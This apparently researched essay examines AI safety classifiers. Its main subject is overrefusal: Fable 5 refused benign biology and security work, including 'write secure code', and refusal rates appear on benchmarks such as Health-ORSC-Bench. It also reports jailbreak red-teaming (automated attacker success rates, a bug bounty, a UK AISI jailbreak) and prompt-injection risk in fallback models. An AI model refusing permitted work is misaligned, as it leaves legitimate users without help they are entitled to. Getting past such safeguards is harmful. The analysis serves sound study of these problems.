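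The weaker model may also refuse, so a protein designer could get no answer from either Fable or Opus. On the RefusalBench leaderboard, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign protein design prompts.

A classifier meant to protect the public can make a user's AI agent less secure when it diverts a harmless task to a fallback model. The fallback model may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. In Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack in the coding tests was against a fallback model, as were 21 of the 29 in the browser tests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) makes this point, but it says that every successful attack was against the fallback model, which isn't true of the browser tests.

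### Complaints from security researchers and biology users

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, who wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". She gave reading a blog post as one example. Matt Suiche, an experienced security specialist, told TechCrunch that even asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

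These were mistakes by Anthropic's own standards, since its July post on cybersecurity lists secure coding as a benign use. Anthropic did intend to block requests to write exploits.

In biology, too, most of the wrong refusals were deliberate, because Anthropic had blocked almost the whole subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, and quotes one observer who said in August that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Constantin also reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Stopping partway can be more disruptive than refusing at the start, because the user may have to check which parts are complete before continuing elsewhere.

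People with complaints are more likely to post, so these reports cannot establish how common the errors were. But they show that the errors affected specialists doing ordinary work, and outside benchmarks support this with numbers.

### Distorted benchmark scores

Independent evaluators could let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 would not answer, count those questions as failures or leave them out, and each choice measured something different.

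Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, calculated scores in two ways. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the results for its overall index and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refused questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

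Refusals lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.22 percentage points on the index, which covers many kinds of work, but by 37.6 points on the science questions. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered that share of the science questions after Fable 5 refused them, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the test. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

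The higher GPQA score includes answers from another model, and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong, so neither measures how much Fable 5 knows about science. For a chemist who uses the API without fallback, though, the lower score is a fair guide to how often the system will answer correctly.

Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks with checkable outcomes, had similar problems. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The safeguards flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

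Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. On the same tasks, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Opus 4.8 therefore passed about 30% fewer tasks than Fable 5, which is a rough measure of how much a fallback lowers the pass rate on long tasks. The diverted tasks had a pass rate of 17.6%, but comparing that with 22.8% gives a poorer measure, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

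Over all the tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, so including the diverted tasks widened Fable 5's deficit from one point to two. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because if Opus 4.8 had handled 35% of the tasks at those pass rates, Fable 5's overall pass rate would have been about 21%. Opus 4.8's actual share may have been smaller, or the evaluators may have counted some refused tasks differently.

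Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, tested Fable 5 before the launch and saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in the result, and Fable 5 still came first. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the fallback rate for one programming test, ProgramBench, at 100%, so a score for "Fable 5" on that test would not measure Fable 5's performance.

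Some evaluators could not fully test the model. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect jailbreaks and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its reasoning test private, declined to run its verified evaluation under those terms.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that removing the safeguards would not solve the measurement problem. A score without them measures a model the public cannot use, and a score with them can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. Reporting both, as Vals AI did, seems to be the best practical solution.

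Anthropic's table for the September versions provides a cleaner comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were not about cybersecurity. Random variation between runs could explain part of a gap that size.

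The same confusion can affect users' trust. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmark company showed within a day that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had earlier used a hidden safeguard for AI development, which Willison says caused a "huge outcry", and this probably made it harder for users to believe that the model itself had not changed.

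### How a small average can hide a blocked profession

A fallback rate below 5% and a refusal rate near 100% can both be accurate. If w_g is the share of sessions that come from group g, and r_g is the share of that group's sessions with a fallback, the average is

r = Σ w_g × r_g.

Suppose biologists account for 3% of sessions and see a fallback in 95% of them, while everyone else sees one in 2% of theirs. The average is 4.8%, within Anthropic's figure. If a group accounts for less than about 5% of sessions, every one of its sessions could have a fallback and the average could still be just under 5%.

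The average also reveals little about how much harm fallbacks do. If a fallback harms a biologist ten times as much as it harms other users, the biologists in this example bear about 94% of the total harm, though they account for only 3% of the sessions. A developer who tracked only the average could miss nearly all of that harm.

Long jobs can also have a much higher rate. Heloir Yan notes in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic counted sessions, not requests. The difference is small for someone typing a question into a chat window, but an AI agent that works for eight hours makes many requests in one session.

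Suppose a typical session has five exchanges and a 5% chance of at least one fallback. If the risk were the same for every exchange, a session with 200 exchanges would have about an 87% chance. The real figure would be lower for most programmers, because fallbacks, like refusals, cluster by subject. Agents that fix software are especially likely to trigger fallbacks, because they read code, error reports and security notices that the user may never have looked at.

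### Anthropic's reason and the critics' reply

Anthropic accepted this overrefusal because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. In its August post on biology, Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. People working in other fields would then also have had to wait, even though the problem mainly concerned biology.

Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic says it covered much more with Fable 5 because it had become more worried about well-resourced attackers and because its newer models were better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed models built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used to deliver gene therapies. Someone could use the same skill to design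 a dangerous virus.

Legitimate biology can also look dangerous. Anthropic points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can describe a weapons project as research of this kind. A classifier that allows all the legitimate work will therefore let some disguised requests through, and Anthropic thought missing one could be catastrophic.

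The broad block was probably better for almost everyone than a delay would have been. Programmers and lawyers got the new model weeks earlier. Biologists got Opus 4.8, which they would have used anyway if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. They were worse off only if they relied on Fable 5 and lost work to an unexpected fallback, or if the early launch took engineers away from improving the classifiers.

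The comparison looks less favourable if Anthropic could have launched with a narrower classifier. It released one on August 7, less than two months after the original launch, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks of that time. The short interval suggests that more work could have prevented much of the blocking. It also supports Anthropic's estimate that this work would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

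Critics also question how much the safeguards help. Etay Maor, a vice president at the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades". He said they slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop the most worrying ones, who have time and money to keep trying. If he is right, the most dangerous attackers will eventually get around a strict threshold, while honest users, who don't try to, will still have legitimate requests refused.

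Launch tests suggest that the safeguards slowed attackers greatly. An automated attacker that could rewind and retry over 400 turns succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. Outside attackers made about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak.

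The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within a few hours it developed a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws, and in about two days it extended the method to multi-step actions. It did not complete a long attack in that time. These results fit Maor's description, but they also fit Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

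None of this shows that every block was useful. Tests of the whole system cannot show how much protection came from refusing to write exploits and how much, if any, came from refusing to "write secure code". To justify the second kind of refusal, Anthropic would need to show that a narrower classifier lets more attacks through.

The benefit may also be temporary. Before the launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could, within six to twelve months, release models of the same class with fewer protections. Attackers could then use those models instead, so blocking them in Fable would prevent less harm, and legitimate users would have more reason to leave.

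### The August biology update

Anthropic's August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. To make the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

The update was mainly for everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, what symptoms mean or how cells work. Anthropic also expected Fable 5 to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback. The company said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

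The 85% figure is therefore another average that may not hold for every profession. If most of the earlier fallbacks came from students and patients, the total could drop by 85% without any change for virologists. Anthropic planned to serve professional researchers through verified access instead.

Total fallbacks must have fallen by less than 85%, unless fallbacks on other subjects fell at least as much. If biology caused half of a product's fallbacks and nothing else changed, the total would have fallen by about 43%. If biology caused a tenth of them, as it might in a coding tool, the total would have fallen by only 8.5%, and a programmer could easily have noticed no improvement.

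The remaining fallbacks probably do less harm than before, even when the classifier makes the same mistake. By August, Fable 5 was passing biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the Opus 4.8 it used at launch.

Anthropic retrained the classifier and also moved its boundary to allow more requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a miss rate.

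The bell-curve model shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose the original classifier diverted 90% of benign biology requests, and its harmful and benign scores were 3 standard deviations apart. It would miss only about one plain harmful request in 100,000, because its threshold was so strict. Cutting benign fallbacks by 85% means diverting 13.5% of benign requests. The number of misses then depends on how much the classifier has improved:

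| Separation after the update | Benign requests diverted | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no better discrimination) | 13.5% | about 1 in 35 |
| 4 | 13.5% | about 1 in 530 |
| 5.4 | 13.5% | about 1 in 100,000 |

All three classifiers would produce the same 85% figure. Only the last reduces wrong fallbacks without missing more harmful requests, and it has to be far better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's change probably combined a looser threshold with a better classifier, since rewritten rules and new training examples could plausibly improve one. A somewhat higher miss rate could be the right choice if the original threshold was stricter than the risk justified.

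### Fewer cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The next large reduction was in cybersecurity, where Fable 5 had flagged more harmless coding since the June retraining. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the September release partly as a response to customers' feedback about safeguards.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the changes reduced cybersecurity false positives by 60%. Axios instead says that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct.

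If 900 of 1,000 interventions are wrong and false positives fall by 60%, total interventions fall by 54%, provided the classifier still catches the same harmful requests. The two percentages are close when most interventions are wrong, but saying a figure applies to "some users" is a much weaker claim than giving an average for everyone.

Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This figure probably refers to the August update rather than a further improvement, since Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

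Part of the change in cybersecurity came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. In samples of real traffic graded by a language model, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked defensive vulnerability finding less often than Fable 5 did. That result follows largely from the new rule.

The results on other defensive work are better evidence that discrimination improved. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from cybersecurity-related sessions with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. These included secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to break-ins, all of which the July rules already classed as benign. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

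Unlike the biology update, this one came with a measurement of misses. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's test set of harmful cybersecurity requests. A perfect score doesn't rule out an increase in misses, because a test set can be too easy to show the effect of a looser threshold. Even if a classifier catches all 300 examples in a set, its true miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1%.

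Tests with attackers help fill this gap. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, so there was no visible loss of resistance to attack. Fable 5.1 also made fewer wrong blocks despite a wider safety margin, and it missed none of the plain harmful requests. A looser threshold alone would be unlikely to produce all of these results, which suggests that Fable 5.1's classifiers got better at telling defenders from attackers, although the new rule also contributed to the lower number of blocks.

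Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The earlier 60% reduction was in cybersecurity false positives, while the 55% reduction was in blocked requests, so multiplying them to conclude that only 18% of the original blocks remain could badly overstate the improvement.

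Even if a new version of the classifier appears as strong as the old one, it may not be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic could remove many blocks by narrowing the safety margin. The classifier would still block plain requests for serious harm, so a test made up of those requests would show no loss of protection, but attackers who disguise their requests would get through more easily. The most informative comparison would therefore give both versions the same disguised attacks and the same harmless requests.

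## Alternatives to a plain yes or no

Fallback gives a flagged user a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Developers can also train a model to answer only the safe part of a request, or set different thresholds for different users.

### Safe completion

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers, called safe completions. OpenAI's earlier method, refusal training, taught models to judge the user's intent and then either answer fully or refuse.

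A question about fireworks shows the weakness of refusal training. A user asks what battery, wiring and current are needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. A display technician might need to know this, and so might someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, gave full specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details.

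GPT-5 declined to give numbers in reply to the engineering version. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit model with symbols instead of values.

OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

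r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0 and a borderline one gets something in between, so the penalty grows with the severity of the harm. A response can earn its helpfulness score by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

With invented scores, the fireworks question might work out like this:

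| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Standards, data sheets and a circuit model without values | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The last row shows a risk in the formula. A slightly unsafe answer can score higher overall than a completely safe one if it is helpful enough. Whether this happens depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

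OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user wants advice or instructions for something illegal to whether the answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model can now give a broad overview when asked how car thieves work. It should still refuse a user who states a harmful intention, even if the policy otherwise allows the information.

### When a partial answer is the best choice

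A third option changes the threshold rule. Suppose a partial answer gives an honest user a share v of the value of a full answer, and gives an attacker a share u of the harmful help. Its expected cost is

(1 − p) × (1 − v) × C_false + p × u × C_miss.

Comparing this with the costs of refusing and of answering fully gives two thresholds instead of one. The partial answer is the cheapest option when the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), lie between

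[(1 − v)/(1 − u)] × C_false/C_miss and (v/u) × C_false/C_miss.

There is a gap between these two numbers whenever the partial answer keeps more of the value than of the danger (v > u).

Suppose answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and a partial answer gives an honest user 60% of the value of a full answer but gives an attacker only 5%. The system should answer fully when the probability of harm is below 0.042%, refuse when it is above 1.2%, and give the partial answer in between. A system limited to yes or no would switch from answering to refusing at 0.1%. At that probability, the partial answer has 45% of the expected loss of either a full answer or a refusal.

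Safe completion helps honest users whose requests fall between 0.1% and 1.2%, because a yes-or-no system would refuse them. Those whose requests fall between 0.042% and 0.1% lose some detail that a yes-or-no system would have given them. Safe completion can therefore reduce refusals and still give some people worse answers.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but this comparison was less controlled because those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

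In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while answers to benign and malicious prompts stayed about as safe as before. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

Human reviewers then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and did not show them its content policy or tell them which model wrote each answer.

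| Model | Answers rated safe | Rated the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Because the reviewers had not seen the policy, their ratings make it less likely that the new models did well only by matching OpenAI's own rules.

The automated helpfulness scores are weaker evidence about overrefusal. In the controlled comparison, scores rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain could come from more informative refusals.

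The researchers also scored helpfulness only for answers that the grader had judged safe. If a refusal-trained model gives a fireworks technician full specifications, that answer counts as unsafe and is left out of the average helpfulness score. The results therefore don't show what the technician loses when a newer model withholds the specifications.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that leaves a model's refusal boundary unchanged and steers its responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If it works as intended, each wrong refusal would do users less harm, but the number of wrong refusals would stay the same.

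### Health-ORSC-Bench

Counting only refusals cannot distinguish a useful partial answer from an evasive one. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both overrefusal and safe completion on health questions.

The dataset follows the approach of OR-Bench. Kimi K2, an open model with few safety restrictions, rewrote 2,306 harmful prompts in categories such as self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation as 39,886 supposedly harmless ones. The dataset includes the 31,920 that at least four of seven guard models judged harmless. Its hard subset has about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least ten of the 30 models in the study.

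The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases. To measure safe completion, they used Grok 4 to assess whether each answer was safe and how much of the request it fulfilled. The safe completion rate is the share of prompts that got a safe answer with at least partial help or concrete alternatives.

The table shows refusal rates on the hard subset for 11 of the models, overall and in two of the seven categories. "Mental abuse" covers prompts derived from requests to manipulate someone psychologically.

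| Model | All hard prompts | Biological or chemical harm | Mental abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.5% | 61.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 63.2% | 36.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.5% | 36.4% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 83.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 20.7% | 61.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.4% | 22.9% |
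| Qwen3-14B | 32.7% | 18.2% | 33.7% |
| Meditron-7B | 6.9% | 4.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar overall rates but nearly opposite weak points. Zhang and colleagues' figures give mixed support for their conclusion that larger frontier models overrefuse more. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-5 mini, and Llama 3.3 70B refused less than Llama 3.1 8B.

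Qwen-Max did best on the two measures together, with almost no refusals and a safe completion rate of about 70%, but it was worse than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models at refusing the original harmful prompts. Meditron-7B, a medical model, also rarely refused, but its safe completion rate was below 10%, so a low refusal rate does not mean that users got help.

GPT-5's refusal and safe completion rates seem to conflict, probably because they were scored by different methods. If it really refused 66.8% of the prompts, it could have given safe completions to at most 33.2%, yet Zhang and colleagues place it among the models with high safe completion rates. Its fireworks answer opened with "Sorry" and then offered concrete alternatives, so phrase matching would count it as a refusal, while Grok 4 could count it as a safe completion. The high refusal rates for models trained this way may therefore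 include many useful answers.

Some of the prompts may also deserve a refusal. Kimi K2's instructions were to keep the intention of the original harmful prompt and avoid language that might activate moderation systems, which could easily produce disguised harmful requests. One resulting prompt is a request for a scheme to recolour skin images so that they support an "illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like help with faking a diagnosis. Fifteen models refused it, and the benchmark counts all 15 refusals as errors.

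The human check did not address this problem, because the annotators categorized 196 of the original harmful prompts and did not judge the rewritten ones. Grok 4 labelled some prompts in the hard subset as malicious. Such mistakes are more common in that subset because its prompts were selected based on refusals, as in OR-Bench.

### What a partial answer can still do wrong

A partial answer may still help an attacker, but OpenAI's evidence suggests that safe completion makes such failures less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, human reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to 33% fewer answers from the model trained with safe completion. They gave that rating to half as many answers from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3.

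Safe-completion training made results worse in one area of the controlled comparison, slightly increasing unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

Each answer was graded separately, so the results do not show what an attacker could assemble from many partial answers. If combining answers gave an attacker 30% of the harmful help instead of 5%, refusal would become the best choice at 0.2% instead of 1.2%. OpenAI has since tested GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that adjust their requests over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if every attempt fails. Astra did better than earlier models, which is some evidence that attackers find it harder to get dangerous detail by building on its partial answers.

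A partial answer can also mislead an honest user who mistakes it for a complete one. Someone who asks how to stop taking a sedative might get general advice to reduce the dose slowly, follow it without a proper schedule, and suffer more harm than if they had been refused and gone to a pharmacist instead.

There is less evidence on this risk. GPT-5's fireworks answer was explicit about what it left out, and OpenAI's training rewards transparent refusals. But the human reviewers only compared answers and did not have to rely on them. Zhang and colleagues define a safe completion as one that acknowledges risks and gives accurate information, but they do not instruct Grok 4 to check for warnings or medical accuracy. A confident but incomplete answer could therefore score well.

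### Thresholds that depend on the user

Safe completion does not help a technician who needs the actual numbers. A system needs some information about the person asking before it can give those numbers to the technician but not to a bomb-maker.

This knowledge can change the estimated probability of harm, as with the stricter boundary that OpenAI sets for Astra users it considers higher risk.

It can also change how much harm a miss would do. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to users it believes are under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods. An answer about extreme dieting may do more harm to a teenager than to an adult, even if the teenager is no more likely to have bad intentions. If the answer does three times as much harm, the threshold should fall to about a third of its usual level. Astra followed these rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol in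 all six categories OpenAI tested. The tests do not count adults who may be refused because the system mistakes them for teenagers.

To see how much knowing the user's group can matter, suppose a million people send the same question about exploiting a software flaw, and 1,000 of them are attackers. A verification program accepts 60% of the honest users and 1% of the attackers. Among the rest, a warning flag marks 2% of the honest users and 40% of the attackers. The last column of the table weights errors as in the earlier example and assumes a partial answer is worth 60% as much as a full one to an honest user and 5% as much to an attacker.

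| Group | Honest users | Attackers | Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the system knows nothing else | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Partial answer |
| Verified | 599,400 | 10 | 0.0017% | Full answer |
| Unverified, no flag | 391,608 | 594 | 0.15% | Partial answer |
| Unverified, flagged | 7,992 | 396 | 4.7% | Refusal |

The words are identical in every row, but the probability of harm in the riskiest group is about 2,800 times that in the safest.

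If each wrong refusal counts as one unit of loss, a system that must treat everyone alike and can only answer or refuse has an expected loss of 999,000. Giving everyone a partial answer reduces this to about 450,000, answering verified users and refusing everyone else reduces it to about 410,000, and combining the two, as in the table, reduces it to about 204,000.

### Verified access programs

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer looser safeguards to people they have checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. The program does not include Fable, but Mythos is the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* offers expanded access to "vetted research organizations", which suggests that Anthropic checks the institution as well as the scientist.

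PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI then added tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the checks on individuals, which include a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those at banks, and signals such as the health of the user's device. OpenAI uses a company called Persona for the verification. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Organisations go through a separate process and use OpenAI's intake form to provide their identity, professional use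 of the models and legal attestations.

According to OpenAI's help pages, the levels unlock the following:

| Access | What it unlocks |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but standard safeguards on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and eligibility for GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

In early September, OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and then extend that access through Daybreak Blue. In November, users still needed Daybreak Red to get reduced refusals on Astra. OpenAI has also given an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government AI institutes in the US and UK so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

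Even after approval, classifiers can still block or reroute a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous, and the model itself can decline. A wrong setting can also leave approved users with the standard safeguards. With GPT-6.1 Terra, an API request that leaves out the Daybreak option gets these safeguards even if OpenAI has approved the organisation. Better classifier discrimination would not fix the resulting refusals, though they look to the user like any other overrefusal.

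### False credentials, excluded users and privacy

Verification establishes someone's identity but not their intentions. An attacker might forge documents, take over an approved account or have a legitimate job in security.

In the example with a million users, a full answer would remain the best response until the verified group became about 25 times as risky. That might happen if 25% of attackers passed the check instead of 1%, or if each of the ten attackers who passed sent 25 times as many requests as an honest user. A full answer would also stop being best if the unlocked answers were 25 times as dangerous. A program that unlocks more powerful models therefore needs stricter checks, which may be why OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

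The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Any honest defenders among them lost access because of this fault. OpenAI apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the fault had let unqualified people in.

Other honest users may never get access. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to anyone whom verification shows to be under 18. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it, so a rejected researcher may not know what to correct. Daybreak does let individuals apply, which matters in a field with many freelancers. Programs that require an institutional affiliation exclude more people. For example, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, only a principal investigator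 or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution can register for the company's separate team plan for scientists, so an independent biologist would not qualify.

Verification can leave honest users who remain unverified worse off. In the example, the average probability of harm is 0.25% among unverified users, compared with 0.1% among all users, because most honest users are now verified. Before the program existed, a yes-or-no system with a threshold of 0.2% would have answered everyone. Afterwards, if it did not use flags, it would refuse about 400,000 honest people.

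Verification also reduces privacy, including for honest users, because they give up anonymity and link a government ID to an account that may hold sensitive questions. OpenAI says Daybreak does not change a customer's data retention settings, but an identity check still involves another company and more personal data. Some honest people will decline to verify for that reason, including those who study surveillance or have reason to fear their own government. The system would then group them with riskier users, although their decision may have nothing to do with their intentions.

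## Whether good judgment requires dangerous knowledge

Even when a system has checked who is asking, it still has to judge what its answer could do in the wrong hands. One argument holds that no system can do this well without becoming dangerous itself:

1. To tell a harmful laboratory question from a harmless one, a judge must know what would work.
2. Anyone who knows what would work could help someone cause harm.
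3. Therefore, a system that judges such questions better is also more dangerous.

If the argument is sound, each harmful answer from a system with better judgment would also do more damage. Its developer would then have reason to lower the refusal threshold, giving up some of the gain from better discrimination.

But "knowing what would work" covers three abilities: sorting a request by subject, assessing whether a given answer would work, and producing an answer that works. A system can have some of these without the others.

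| Ability | Example, for a question about growing a virus | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Recognising that the question is about virology | Almost none |
| Assessing | Telling whether a proposed method would succeed | Discarding methods that would fail |
| Producing | Writing a method that succeeds | Following it |

The first step of the argument is false for many requests. Someone with no training in biology can see that a request to make a virus spread more easily is dangerous, because the harmful goal is in the request. A judge needs to assess methods mainly when a request includes a technique but no purpose, or when an attacker has disguised the purpose.

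The second step is false for sorting but largely true for assessing. Suppose one in 200 of the methods a weak model writes would work. Someone with unlimited access to a perfect assessor would find a working method after about 200 tries on average. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft severity scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if only some of its outputs work and only an expert can tell which, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

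### Recognising harm without the ability to cause it

Very small models can partly distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested five base models, not trained to refuse, with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording and sentence structure. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one in 89% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model.

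On the bell-curve model, these figures correspond to separations of about 1.7 to 3.3. A classifier that caught 95% of the harmful prompts would wrongly flag about 46% of the harmless ones at the lower end and 5% at the upper end. The models therefore contain information about harm, but not always enough for a usable classifier. The prompts also came from templates that paired harmful actions with harmless ones, so the results are weak evidence about requests that only a specialist could judge.

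A small classifier can also beat a larger one if its training suits the task. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used a classifier to find medical text in training data. The classifier combined two 61-million-parameter models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, so that it could use the context on both sides of a word such as "virus". Its F1 score was 0.880, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

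The small classifier did depend on more capable models for its labels. Rathi and Radford derived these labels from the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model, and used Claude models to identify which features were medical. They warn that such labels will be harder to get as models grow, because developers will have fewer models stronger than their own to learn from.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated recognising harm from producing it inside a single model. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight W a score,

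I = W × ∂L/∂W,

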